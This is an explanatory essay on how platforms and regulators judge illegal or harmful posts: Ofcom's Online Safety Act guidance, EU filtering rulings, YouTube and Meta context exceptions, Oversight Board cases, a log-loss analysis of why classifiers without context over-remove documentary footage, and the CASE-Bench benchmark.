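Content is not illegal merely because it depicts a crime. A moderator looking at a video of a violent attack must decide whether the person who posted it committed an offence by doing so, but need not decide whether the attacker broke the law. The resident's film of the bombed shopping street shows the results of a murder, but that alone does not make any of the four posts illegal.

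Posting a video of animal cruelty cannot make an animal suffer, so nobody can commit the main cruelty offence by uploading one. The post may still be illegal if it encourages or helps plan further cruelty, or if it falls under a separate offence of sending obscene material. Ofcom says a "like" on a cruelty video does not by itself show that the user intends or expects more cruelty, but a caption promising to hurt more animals if people like the video does.

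When somebody reposts content, the company must treat the repost as new content and consider the likely state of mind of the person who reposted it, not the original author. Child sexual abuse material and extreme pornography are illegal whoever shares them, so recognising the file is usually enough to judge it illegal, as in *Ferber*. For most other priority offences, which the Act lists by name, two users can post identical files and only one of the posts may be illegal. If a bot posts the file, the company considers the state of mind of whoever controls the bot.

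### Working through a terrorist publication

One of the terrorism offences is disseminating a terrorist publication. Ofcom's diagram is easiest to apply to the post by the attackers' supporter, whose caption approved of the bombing and called for more.

On the conduct question, the post must be a publication, which Ofcom describes as a self-contained piece of content meant for repeated exposure. A video can qualify. A reasonable person must be able to understand the post as encouraging terrorism, or it must be useful to terrorists and available wholly or mainly for that purpose. Encouragement includes glorification, and one of Ofcom's examples is footage of insurgent attacks with commentary explicitly praising them. At least one person whom the post could encourage must also be able to see it, which Ofcom considers reasonable to infer in most cases where even one other user has access. The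 supporter's public post meets all these conditions if the caption and the clip count as one publication. If they don't, a moderator can consider the related offence of encouraging terrorism, which covers statements of any kind.

The mental element is intent or recklessness. Ofcom thinks a company can rarely infer intent unless the poster has stated it or tried to disguise the content. The supporter stated his intent by calling for more attacks. That also answers the third question, because no defence is available to someone who intended to encourage terrorism. The company must therefore remove his post.

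The first question clears the newsroom's post, since reporting on terrorism is not an offence. The archive's case number and coordinates should clear its post too, although Ofcom warns that material is more likely to count as terrorist when the company doesn't recognise the poster. The gore account's case is less certain. A laughing emoji might be a kind of celebration, but "wait for the end" doesn't suggest that anyone should copy the attack.

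The later questions matter more if the bombers made the video themselves. For example, a stranger might repost, without comment, a message in which one of them explains why he is about to kill people. Ofcom lists such "martyrdom" videos among its examples of terrorist publications, unless the context suggests another purpose, such as research. Once the video counts as encouragement, Ofcom tells companies to assume that the poster recognised the risk unless they have clear evidence that he did not, and they don't have to look for that evidence. If the poster had written that he did not share or endorse the bomber's views, he might have a defence. The moderator would then have to judge whether a reasonable person would find the disclaimer genuine. Adding "lol" or "joking" to a post in a far-right group does not necessarily prevent it from being judged illegal.

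So for this offence, a platform can often infer the state of mind from the conduct. This presumption resembles the Virginia clause that let jurors infer intent from a burning cross, the "shortcut" to which Justice O'Connor objected. Ofcom's version is milder because a company should consider the poster and the setting before deciding whether a video encourages terrorism, and because removal is a much lighter consequence than prison. But a classifier that presumed intent without first considering the poster and the setting would remove the journalist's copy of the video along with the supporter's.

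Ofcom sometimes avoids a difficult mental element by choosing a different offence. During a livestreamed attack, moderators are unlikely to learn the attacker's motive in time to apply the definition of terrorism, so Ofcom directs them instead to the offence of threatening behaviour, which depends on whether a reasonable person would be likely to suffer fear or alarm. More generally, it tells companies to start with the offence that has the simplest criteria, since one offence is enough to require removal.

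### Which facts must the company consider?

Section 192 requires companies to use "all relevant information that is reasonably available". For every offence in the table, Ofcom's list includes the content and anything useful that a complainant supplies. The other items on the list vary by offence.

| Offence | What else a social media company should consult |
|---|---|
| Disseminating terrorist publications | Enough earlier messages to show the nature of the thread; the poster's profile; publicly known events in the UK |
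| Supporting a banned organisation | Earlier messages; the profile; the government's list of banned groups; databases of logos and flags, where available |
| Possessing information useful to terrorists | Publicly known events, but only if the information also has clear innocent uses, as a map does |
| Sending knowingly false and harmful messages | The profile, to check whether the sender is a recognised news publisher |
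| Sending obscene images of torture or cruelty | Nothing |

The last row matters for war footage. Ofcom limits its detailed guidance on this offence to atrocious material, such as graphic scenes of real torture or of killing for amusement. It considers war reporting and evidence of war crimes very unlikely to be illegal where the depiction has a clear political or teaching objective. But its list for this offence doesn't include the account's profile, so a moderator who kept to the list would have to find that objective in the post or in a complaint. An archive that explains its work only in its profile might therefore not benefit from this guidance. However, companies may and should use other relevant information they hold, provided they process it lawfully.

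Under the Act, what information is reasonably available to a company depends partly on its size and capacity, and on whether human moderators, automated systems or both make the judgement. Ofcom has not adopted a lower standard for automated systems, though the second factor could have led to one. It takes a "technology-agnostic" approach "for the time being", and treats information available to an average company as available to the smallest one too.

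In 2024 Ofcom said the main automated tools it was then recommending only matched uploads against known content. It expected the more complex judgements to arise mostly from complaints and reports by trusted organisations. It also said it could not excuse companies from considering readily available information that might show a post to be lawful. A company would therefore take a risk if it gave its classifier only the image and then argued that the caption was unavailable. It is less clear whether facts count as readily available if they exist somewhere on the service but would take substantial resources to retrieve for every post.

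A platform may have good legal reasons not to use a fact it holds, even if that fact would make its classifier more accurate. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection asked Ofcom to add information about users' connections and other people's comments. Ofcom refused because inferring guilt from someone's contacts would create serious human rights risks, and searching through this material would intrude on the privacy of everyone involved. Data protection law also limits companies to the personal data they need.

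### Does the test encourage companies to remove too much?

*The Bypass Strategy* (2024), an article written in response to Ofcom's draft guidance, argues that criminal offences are designed for courts, which have time and evidence. In January 2010 a man joked on Twitter about blowing up Robin Hood Airport. A court convicted him, and he did not win his final appeal until 2012. The article concludes that nobody can reasonably expect a platform to decide in seconds whether such a post is a crime.

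Ofcom lets companies avoid judging whether content is illegal if their own terms already prohibit everything that would be illegal and they enforce those terms properly. A company that bans all sexual content, for example, does not have to decide which sexual content is criminal. It could also ban every threat, including obviously sarcastic ones, and ignore intent and defences entirely. The article calls this the bypass strategy. It objects that criminal law considers intent and defences precisely to protect speech, so the state is giving companies a reason to adopt rules that it could not impose itself.

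Broad rules are also easier to automate. A filter can enforce "no discussion of Channel crossings" by looking for keywords, but identifying the offence of assisting unlawful immigration requires someone to work out what the poster was doing. A company's measured accuracy might improve after it adopted the cruder rule, because its moderators would have fewer difficult distinctions to get wrong. The article treats the alternative as unworkable, so it does not reject broad rules. It recommends that Ofcom say how much error it will tolerate, issue safeguards for companies that use broad rules, and publish model terms that go no further than the law.

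Ofcom told its critics that it cannot replace the test for illegal content because Parliament set the definition. It said companies must have regard to free expression, but also have a right to decide what to host, which Ofcom has no power to override. It refused to treat large amounts of lawful activity as illegal merely because a small proportion might be. Ofcom also had to answer groups with the opposite worry, such as the Molly Rose Foundation, which feared that Ofcom's emphasis on free expression would make companies too slow to remove harmful posts.

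This is a good answer to the charge that Ofcom misread the Act. It is a weaker answer to the argument about incentives, because the law could still encourage a company to write broad rules that it was already free to write. The 2026 guidance keeps the passage about relying on a company's own terms, adding only that companies should consider the effect on users' expression. But the article describes a risk that it says may never materialise. Platforms had broad rules before the Act, and public pressure to leave posts up works against any incentive to broaden them.

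The Online Safety Act Network's *Annex D Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* notes that members of the House of Lords raised similar fears of excessive removal when they debated this clause in July 2023, before the Act passed. Open Rights Group's *Response to Ofcom consultation Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) cites a legal opinion that the resulting interference with speech would be unforeseeable. Under European human rights law, an unforeseeable interference is not "prescribed by law", so it would be unlawful whether or not it was proportionate.

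The lawyer Graham Smith applied this argument to automated detection in SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025). Ofcom had proposed that some larger services look for tools to detect fraud, grooming, encouragement of suicide and other harms, and use any that met its criteria. The companies would choose the balance between precision and recall, and Ofcom set no numerical limit on false positives. Smith noted that a detection would give only "reason to suspect" illegality, which is less than section 192 requires for a judgement. A review would follow, but people would have to check only an "appropriate proportion" of the detections, so a second automated system might make the final decision. Ofcom accepted that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services.

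In the same 2025 consultation, SCL reports, Ofcom proposed hash matching for visual terrorism content, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with fingerprints of known files. A match is enough for abuse images, but for a bomber's video it identifies the file and does not show the reposter's state of mind, so someone still has to ask Ofcom's three questions. Draft amendments to Ofcom's codes of practice went to the Secretary of State on 16 November 2026, according to DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026).

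### What European law demands of a filter

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered filters more directly in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), a copyright case. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes platforms liable when users upload protected works without permission, unless the platforms have made their best efforts to prevent it. Poland asked the court to annul the article, arguing that platforms could comply only by filtering everything before publication. The court agreed that the article in effect required automatic filters, at least on large services, and that this limited free expression. But it upheld the article because of its safeguards.

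The most important safeguard bars platforms from using measures that block lawful uploads. The judges repeated an earlier holding that a filter which "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content is incompatible with freedom of expression. Users have a right to use protected works for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody or pastiche. A parody of a song may contain a long stretch of the original, so a tool that correctly matches the recording can still block a lawful upload. In paragraph 86 of the judgment, reproduced by the legal database IPPT (2022), the judges added that some copyright exceptions differ between member states. The same upload may therefore be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

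The Court of Justice limited what the law can require of a filter and did not require one that understands parody. A platform cannot be required to block content in advance if, to know that the content was unlawful, it would need to make an "independent assessment" of it using the rightholder's information and the copyright exceptions. The Court accepted that in some cases a platform can act only after the rightholder notifies it. This suits classifiers, which can handle plain copies, while uploads whose legality depends on purpose stay up until somebody examines them.

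"Adequately" is still vague. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the ruling because platforms can now argue that they need to filter only obvious cases. But it complained that the judges gave no parameters for deciding when to block and avoided saying whether any automated tool could meet their test. The ruling concerns filters that copyright law effectively compels, so it does not directly settle how far a platform may go under its own rules. It came after Brexit, so it does not bind British courts.

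The phrase "independent assessment" came from *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (C-18/18), a 2019 judgment of the same court. A Facebook user had called the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek a "corrupt oaf", among other insults, and the Austrian courts found the post unlawful. The Court of Justice held that EU law allows a national court to order Facebook to remove identical posts, whoever publishes them. The order can also cover "equivalent" posts, which are worded differently but convey essentially the same message. It must specify what to look for, such as the name of the person and the substance of the insult, and Facebook must not have to make its own assessment of posts that are worded differently.

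In the Austrian case, a judge had already considered one statement, and the filter only had to find it again. This resembles Justice Douglas's proposal that a civil court rule on each book first. In the Polish case, no judge had considered the user's parody before the filter screened it, so the exceptions needed more protection.

A weakness of the Austrian approach is that an order covering identical words "whoever publishes them" could apply to a newspaper that quotes the insult in a report on the lawsuit, even though the newspaper's purpose is different. Ofcom's rule on reposts would require a new judgement in that case. EFF criticised the 2019 ruling for ignoring how search tools work in practice and underestimating how easily such screening could become excessive.

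*Russmedia* (C-492/23), a later judgment from December 2025, takes another approach to missing facts. The Court of Justice considered an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. It held that data protection law requires the operator to identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, and then to check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has her explicit consent. Analysing the photograph could not have shown whether the woman agreed to its use, so the operator has to obtain that fact from outside the content.

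### Reasons and complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 bars governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything they host, and it gives users rights after a decision goes against them. When a hosting company removes or restricts a post for being illegal or breaking its terms, Article 17 requires it to give the affected user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the company relied on, the law or contract term it applied, why the content violates it, and whether the company used automation to detect the content or make the decision.

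A company would struggle to meet that duty with only a score or an explanation generated afterwards, because the Act requires it to give the facts it actually relied on. This is easier if its system records separate findings, for example that the footage shows two bodies and that the system found no caption explaining why.

Article 20 requires online platforms, except most small firms, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. They must reverse the decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise this process, and a platform may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means".

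The limit applies to the complaint, so a classifier can make the first decision alone, and the archive's post might be removed before a person reviews it. In its complaint, the archive can supply information the classifier never received, such as its case number, its reasons for publishing and evidence about who runs the account. The Act does not specify how long the reviewer must spend on the case or how far they may rely on an automated recommendation. If the complaint fails, the archive can still go to court or to a certified dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

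## How do platforms write these distinctions into their rules?

A platform can remove a lawful post for breaking its terms, so those terms need their own exceptions. The earliest terms left nearly everything to moderators' judgement. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) draws on interviews and internal documents to show how YouTube and Facebook replaced these open-ended standards with rules.

In mid-2006, a team of ten at YouTube moderated videos around the clock using one page of bullet points that told them to remove content such as animal abuse, visible nudity and blood. Within months, the page had grown into a six-page booklet. By 2011, uploads had more than doubled, YouTube had outsourced moderation, and its moderators had a regularly updated book of precise rules, many written as exceptions to other rules.

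Facebook's early drafts told moderators to take down anything mean, racist or bullying. Dave Willner, who wrote most of a 15,000-word replacement in 2009, did not believe that forty college students would agree on what was racist. He wanted moderators to reach the same decision on a post regardless of who reviewed it. He said they could consistently delete photos with orange hats in them, but not photos with ugly clothes. Facebook's first moderators had mostly been students much like its users. As the company hired teams in Dublin and Hyderabad and its users became more diverse, it could no longer rely on shared assumptions to clarify vague instructions.

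Facebook's rule on threats told moderators to remove a post if it specified any three of four things: a time, a place, a method and a target. Unlike the recklessness test in *Counterman*, the rule did not consider the speaker's state of mind. Moderators would therefore remove an obvious joke about blowing up a named airport next Tuesday but leave up "you know what's coming", even if the recipient had good reason to fear the sender.

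Bullying was harder to turn into a rule because it depends on a difference in power and a history of contact, and moderators could see neither. Facebook generally settled for removing a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and they didn't like it. Jud Hoffman, who managed the company's global policy at the time, told Klonick he was sure that people gamed this rule.

### What counts as context on YouTube

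Willner also had to write rules about art. "There are no art pixels", he told Klonick, but he realised that moderators rarely needed to identify art, because the question only came up when a work might break another rule, such as the one on nudity.

YouTube's policy on educational, documentary, scientific and artistic content, or EDSA, has the same structure, because reviewers turn to the uploader's context only after finding a violation. In an American obscenity trial, the prosecutor has to prove that a work lacks serious value. On YouTube, the uploader has to supply the context, and YouTube does not guarantee an exception even then. It gives most exceptions to content with at least one of these:

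- **Basic facts.** The video identifies the people in it, describes what is happening, when and where, or explains why the footage is there.
- **Condemnation, opposing views or satire.** The video criticises a hateful ideology, for example, or corrects a false claim with information from an authoritative source.
- **Discouragement.** The video tells viewers not to copy a dangerous act and explains the harm it could do.

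YouTube illustrates the policy with pairs of examples, and in several of them the footage could be identical. Surgery footage with open wounds is more likely to get an exception if the video explains which operation is taking place and why, and less likely if the title promises to "gross out" the viewer. Security footage of a violent robbery is more likely to get one if it comes with details of the crime than if it has a laughing emoji over the victims. A brief nude scene in a play is more likely to get one as part of the longer story than in a compilation with vulgar text. Production credits can help a realistic staged killing qualify by making it clear to viewers that it is a performance.

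Courts and YouTube value the same explanation for different reasons. In *Jersild*, the court treated the presenter's introduction as evidence of what the broadcaster was trying to do. YouTube says it credits context because context can make content less harmful to viewers. A surgeon who uploads unexplained footage for her students has an educational purpose but may not get an exception, because a stranger who comes across the video learns nothing from it. A man who enjoys gore might get an exception by adding accurate commentary.

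For the same reason, YouTube cares where the context appears. A title or description can be enough for some videos, but YouTube may disregard comments, tags and channel descriptions because viewers don't always see them. For hate speech, violent criminal organisations, child safety, and suicide and self-harm, as for graphic violence, the context must be in the picture or the soundtrack, where it still reaches people who watch the video embedded on another site. YouTube adds in an older post that, for its higher-risk categories, viewers must be able to tell that the creator does not aim to promote the material. A documentary about the Second World War may therefore include speeches by Nazi leaders if it gives the history around them, but a news broadcast gets no automatic exception. YouTube may also allow slurs in a comedy roast if the video shows the target taking part willingly.

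The German court that acquitted the seller of crossed-out swastikas also looked for opposition to Nazism in the depiction itself. Rules that look for context in the material itself suit automation better than most legal tests do, because a system that receives the video, soundtrack, title and description has most of what YouTube tells its reviewers to consider.

### Public interest, by the minute

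YouTube may also make an exception for content in the public interest, even if the uploader adds no explanation. Its examples include parliamentary proceedings, campaign speeches, and a speaker at a public hearing who disputes official health guidance. *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025) found that YouTube had added this kind of content to the exceptions in several policies, including those on hate speech and misinformation.

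YouTube's reviewers had more specific instructions than the public did. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes training material from December 2024. YouTube had previously removed a public-interest video if a quarter of it broke the rules, and the new material raised that limit to half. YouTube would have removed a forty-minute discussion with fifteen offending minutes under the old limit, but could leave it up under the new one.

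In *Miller*, the jury had to consider the work "as a whole". Measuring the fraction of a video that is offending is a much easier way to do something similar, and two reviewers who time it should get the same answer. But the length of the offending part may have little to do with how harmful it is. In one training example, a South Korean commentator imagined the country's former president in a guillotine during part of a video more than three hours long. YouTube left the video up because most of it discussed the president's impeachment and arrest, and because it considered an execution by guillotine infeasible. One explicit, workable threat would take up even less of the running time, so reviewers still have to judge the risk separately.

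The instructions also told reviewers to lean towards leaving a video up when the value of free expression might outweigh the risk of harm, and to ask a superior if in doubt. Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate said that looser moderation across the industry saved companies money and had nothing to do with free speech. A YouTube spokesperson replied that what counts as the public interest keeps changing. According to The Star, YouTube removed 192,586 videos for hate and abuse in the first quarter of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier. The increase does not show whether moderation became looser, because it could reflect more hateful uploads or better detection as easily as stricter decisions.

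### What context may not save

YouTube lists thirteen kinds of content that it may not allow even with context. They include child sexual abuse material, decapitations, and footage or audio of violent sexual assaults. The list also covers an attacker's own footage of a deadly attack, if it shows weapons, violence or injured victims, and unmodified copies of material made by violent groups. Several entries are instructions, including how to build a bomb or die by suicide. The rest include people's private information, hardcore pornography and spam.

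YouTube's rule on child abuse material matches *Ferber*, in which the harm to the child ruled out a defence of artistic value. Its rule on pornography is stricter than American law, under which an explicit film with serious value is not obscene. The poster's purpose matters less for bomb-making instructions, because readers can use them just as well when a historian publishes them.

### Meta's lists, warnings and age limits

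Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has more than 15,000 reviewers, and its current rules on gore leave them little room for judgment. Under its *Violent and Graphic Content* policy, the outcome depends largely on what is visible.

| What the post contains | What Meta does |
|---|---|
| Video of exposed organs, outside a medical setting | Removes it |
| Video of exposed organs in a medical setting, or a still image of them in any setting | Adds a warning screen and limits it to adults |
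| Video or still image of a violent death or its aftermath | Adds a warning screen and limits it to adults |
| Image of an uncovered dead body, with no sign of violence | Limits it to adults |
| Imagery that would get a warning screen, with a remark enjoying the suffering | Removes it, unless the imagery shows self-defence or medical care |

Under these rules, the newsroom's and the archive's posts about the bombed shopping street should stay up for adults behind a warning screen. The gore account's laughing emoji probably counts as a "sadistic remark", so Meta would remove the post. If Meta has designated the bombing as a terrorist attack, its separate policy on dangerous organisations forbids the supporter's caption, because he claims the attack was justified.

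Small changes in the footage would matter more than who posted it. If one of the bodies had exposed organs, Meta would have to remove the video from all four accounts under its list, though the newsroom could still publish a single frame. If the resident had started filming a few seconds earlier and recorded the explosion hitting people, the video would fall under a ban on images of the moment of a designated attack.

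Warning screens and age limits make mistakes less harmful. If a reviewer wrongly treats a news report as disturbing, the report usually loses some viewers but stays up. A court in an obscenity or terrorism case has no such middle option and must either convict or acquit. But Meta does not recommend posts with warning screens to people who don't already follow the account. In *Sexual Violence Awareness-Raising Posts Should Not Be Buried*, Nighat Dad, a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on selected posts, objects that Meta's rules automatically reduce the reach of posts by survivors and their advocates.

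Meta often addresses a user's purpose in a policy's stated aims but not in the rule that reviewers apply. In its 2023 decision about footage from Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, the Oversight Board noted that the stated aims of Meta's violence policy included letting people share graphic content to condemn abuses. But Meta told reviewers to follow the letter of its prohibitions, which made no exception for that purpose.

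### When the purpose is unclear

Other Meta policies do include purpose in the rule. The *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy allows people to report on, neutrally discuss or condemn terrorist groups. A user can write that Al-Shabab claimed responsibility for an attack, or that Al Qaeda is a smaller threat than ISIS, without adding any criticism. This is closer to *Jersild* than a rule that demands condemnation would be. But users must make their intent clear, and reviewers remove a post by default if the intent is unclear. Someone who quotes a terrorist group without a caption therefore breaks the rule, even if they meant to inform people.

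Under the Online Safety Act, a company does not have to remove a post if there are reasonable grounds for a defence. Meta, by default, counts it against users if they don't explain why they posted something.

When the Oversight Board reviewed a case in 2022 about news reporting on the Taliban, Meta said it preferred reviewers not to infer intent, because this reduces subjectivity and bias and allows the policy to work at scale. Even when clear rules make reviewers agree, their shared decision can be wrong. In that same case, two reviewers removed a post that the reporting allowance covered. Meta could not explain why, since it did not require reviewers to document their reasons beyond a classification.

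The rule on slurs is slightly more lenient. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy permits them when the speaker clearly intends to condemn, report or reclaim the word. If the intention is unclear, Meta "may" remove the post but does not have to. Hoffman had told Klonick that a total ban on the N-word would be insensitive to African Americans, while permitting it freely would let people use it as abuse. Meta still has trouble telling these uses apart. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* concerns five posts that the company removed, then restored after the Board asked about them, calling the removals errors. One told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century Indian revolutionary whose name contains a word used as a slur against Dalits.

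### Who may decide that something is news

Facebook's removal of the napalm photograph in 2016 led to a more flexible exception, the newsworthiness allowance, which lets Meta keep up a post that breaks almost any rule if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* lists factors such as whether a country is at war or has a free press, and whether the speech is about politics. Politicians' posts don't qualify automatically, although the speaker's identity may count. When Ukraine's defence ministry posted a video that briefly showed a charred body, Meta kept it up for adults behind a warning screen because it documented an ongoing war.

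This is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and Meta's ordinary reviewers can't apply it themselves. They can only refer a post to specialists on the content policy team. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Meta documented 44 of these decisions, 20 of them for politicians. Six applied broadly, for example to every use of a phrase, while the others each covered a single post. Klonick reported in 2018 that Facebook users flagged more than a million items every day, so very few disputed posts can reach this test. According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, the company declined in August 2026 to explain how it weighs the factors.

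### The teachers who hit children

The Oversight Board's *Videos of Teachers Hitting Children* (2025) decision concerned two videos posted to report abuse and stop it. In the first, posted by an Indian media organisation, a teacher repeatedly hits a young boy and seems to pull at his turban. The boy's face is blurred most of the time, and according to the caption, a state official has called for accountability. In the second, from a page that appears to cover local news in France, a teacher hits a crying child, who falls to the ground. The uploader blurred all the faces and mentioned an investigation in the caption.

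Meta's rule bans videos and photos of non-sexual child abuse "regardless of sharing intent", except in works such as films, cartoons and video games. Its specialists removed the Indian video after a user reported it. An automated system flagged the French video, and Meta removed it without human review and recorded two strikes, or penalties, against the uploader. When the page appealed, specialists confirmed the removal but cancelled the strikes because the page had been trying to raise awareness.

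Meta changed its mind about the French video only while preparing its case for the Board, when it knew that a lawyer for the child's parents had shared the footage with local media. The parents' consent and the blurred faces reduced the harm enough for a newsworthiness allowance, and Meta said it might have decided differently if either had been missing. It left the Indian video down because the post named the school's location and showed the teacher's face, which might let local people identify the boy, and because there was no evidence that his family had agreed.

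A majority of the Board voted to keep both videos up for adults, behind warning screens. They thought identification was unlikely despite clues about location, and treated the parents' consent as helpful but not decisive. They also valued the footage because images of abuse have led to rescues, arrests and disciplinary action in some regions. The minority would have removed both videos, arguing that a child may still be recognisable despite blurring, that the video may stay online indefinitely, and that by the time the child is old enough to object it will be too late. They added that campaigners could describe the abuse in words instead.

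Nobody in this dispute doubted why the pages had posted the videos. The Board's members disagreed about how much risk to a child that purpose could justify, and a reviewer or model would still have had to determine this even after identifying the purpose perfectly.

The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations do not. It asked Meta to write an exception for footage that people share to condemn, report or raise awareness of such abuse, as long as nobody is likely to identify the child. Meta already had an exception for abuse by police officers and soldiers, which did not require the child's identity to be hidden. The Board wanted only specialists to apply the new exception, so it would make their decisions more predictable but have little effect on posts they never review. Meta said in September 2025 that it was considering the recommendation, whose status in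 August 2026 was still "Assessing Feasibility".

### Does writing the exception down help?

In December 2022, the Oversight Board's *India sexual harassment video* decision upheld Meta's choice to restore footage of a group of men assaulting a woman. The Board found that the newsworthiness allowance could not resolve cases like this at scale and asked for a written exception. Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy now includes one, allowing Meta to keep up footage of non-consensual touching, with a warning and an age limit, if the user shares it to raise awareness and not to entertain, nobody can identify the survivor, and the footage contains no nudity.

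Reviewers still made mistakes. Meta's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026) describes a video in which an unidentifiable woman on an Indian bus films and confronts a man who tries to grope her. The caption praised her and criticised the bystanders for not helping. Meta's reviewers removed it, along with a similar video from Brazil. In August 2026, the Oversight Board overturned both decisions. Its *Board Calls On Meta To Protect Content On Women's Safety* blames a gap between the public policy, which the uploader had followed, and Meta's internal guidance for reviewers. A model trained on the reviewers' decisions could learn the same mistake.

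### What replaces the evidence a court would hear

Most of the facts that matter in court have some counterpart in these rules, though often a much narrower one.

| What a court considers | What the platforms mostly use |
|---|---|
| Purpose | An explanation in the video, title or caption |
| Mental element | Clearly stated intent; at Meta, doubt can lead to removal |
| The work as a whole | The surrounding video, or the fraction that breaks the rules |
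| Audience | Age limits and warning screens, which change who sees the post |
| Harmful effect | Lists that settle most of the weighing in advance |
| Evidence from outside the content | Mainly a matter for specialists, as with the French parents' consent |

Visible cues let thousands of reviewers reach similar decisions without questioning anyone, but they are easy to fake. The gore account could copy the archive's caption word for word, and the Board is already concerned about accounts that claim to raise awareness in order to attract attention and make money. A Canadian judge could ask the account's owner for evidence of a genuine purpose, as in *Katigbak*, but a reviewer usually has only the caption.

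Platform rules can also penalise honest users who don't know which cues to provide. Newsroom editors can learn to add a date, a place and a sentence of explanation to footage. A witness who uploads the same footage from a phone without a caption may have the same purpose. He could explain that purpose to a court afterwards, but Meta's rule on dangerous organisations required him to make it clear when he posted.

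## What can a classifier not see, and does telling it help?

A witness who uploads footage without a caption leaves out the fact that would decide his case. If a classifier then removes his post, part of the error comes from the missing information, and better training cannot correct that part.

### Why more training does not help

Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. If s is the model's score, a clip labelled harmful costs −ln(s) and a clip labelled harmless costs −ln(1 − s). Suppose a group of clips all look the same to the model, but annotators who knew the context labelled a share p of them harmful. The model has to give the whole group one score, so its average penalty is:

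L(s) = −p ln(s) − (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

The derivative is −p/s + (1 − p)/(1 − s), which equals zero when s = p. Training therefore pushes the score towards the share of similar inputs that annotators labelled harmful. This share is the probability of harm given the content, or P(harmful | content).

If 900 of 1,000 near-identical clips of a bombing come from people documenting it and 100 from people glorifying it, a model that receives only the clip does best by scoring every one 0.10, for an average penalty of about 0.33. The average penalty would be 0.47 if it scored them all 0.01, and 0.69 if it scored them all 0.50. More examples or a bigger model could make the estimate of 0.10 more precise, but the penalty would not fall below about 0.33, because the labels depend on information that isn't in the clip.

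Because every clip gets the same score, the operator can only leave them all up or remove them all. Leaving them up misses 100 glorifying posts, and removing them takes down 900 documentary ones. Removal does less harm overall if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful removal. A company that considers a miss twenty times as bad would remove everything, knowing that nine in ten of the posts are legitimate. Its classifier could estimate the probabilities perfectly and still produce 900 false positives.

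Real clips usually differ a little. One might carry a broadcaster's logo, which a model could learn to associate with reporting. Such clues reduce the uncertainty, and the argument then applies to whatever is left.

Missing context can also hide harm. Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms*, give the example of someone posting an innocuous picture of a crowded street with the words "I know your address". A classifier that receives only the picture cannot detect the threat.

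### What a caption is worth

Now suppose the operator also gives the model the captions. Of the documentary posters, 80% condemn the attack in their caption, and so do 10% of the glorifying posters, to disguise their intent. Then 720 documentary clips and 10 glorifying clips have a condemning caption, and 180 documentary clips and 90 glorifying clips don't. The best score falls to about 0.01 for a clip with a condemning caption and rises to 0.33 for a clip without one.

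The operator can now remove only the uncaptioned clips. This catches 90 of the 100 glorifying posts and wrongly removes 180 documentary ones, a fifth of the earlier number. But two out of three removals are still mistakes, and they all affect people who posted documentary clips without a caption.

People who post glorifying clips can adapt by adding the caption, which is easy to write. If half of them do, removing the uncaptioned clips catches only 50 glorifying clips and still wrongly removes 180 others. The table extends the calculation to the point where they use the caption as often as everyone else.

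| Glorifying posters who add the caption | Caught | Wrongly removed | Share of removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 50% | 50 | 180 | 22% |
| 80% | 20 | 180 | 10% |

In the last row, the caption carries no information, and an uncaptioned clip scores 0.10 again. If every glorifying poster added the caption, every uncaptioned clip would be honest.

The effect on honest users can be worse than the table suggests, because the operator may adapt too. Consider again the company that treats a miss as twenty times as bad as a wrongful removal. When 10% of glorifying posters use the caption, removing only the uncaptioned clips gives a loss of 10 × 20 + 180 = 380 units, against 900 for removing everything. If 40 more glorifying posters use the caption, bringing the share to half, the loss rises to 50 × 20 + 180 = 1,180 units. The company then does better by going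 back to removing everything, including the clips of the 720 people who captioned them honestly.

A caption can therefore help only if the model uses it correctly and the caption is true often enough to be worth using. Researchers have mostly tested the first condition.

### CASE-Bench

The most direct test is *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures whether people and language models change their safety judgements when they learn the circumstances. The researchers took 450 harmful-looking queries from SORRY-Bench, an existing set of requests for testing refusals, and wrote two contexts for each, one meant to make an answer safe and one meant to make it unsafe, giving 900 items. The contexts cover things like who is asking and why.

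They structured these contexts using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, which depend on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns and on what terms it is shared. For example, a patient can properly share a diagnosis with a doctor, but the doctor can't properly pass it on to the patient's employer.

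Sun and colleagues had about 21 crowdworkers judge each item. They chose that number with a power analysis, which estimates how many judgements a study needs to detect an effect. Many safety benchmarks rely on a majority vote among a handful of annotators, which leaves it unclear whether a difference between two conditions is real or noise. Sun and colleagues found that context had a "substantial and significant" influence on people's judgements (p < 0.0001). Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference, but the p-value doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

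Under the benchmark's one fixed rule, queries in the category of child-related crimes count as unsafe whatever the context, according to the notes in its code repository (BriansIDP's *CASE-Bench*). The rule follows SORRY-Bench and resembles the one in *Ferber*.

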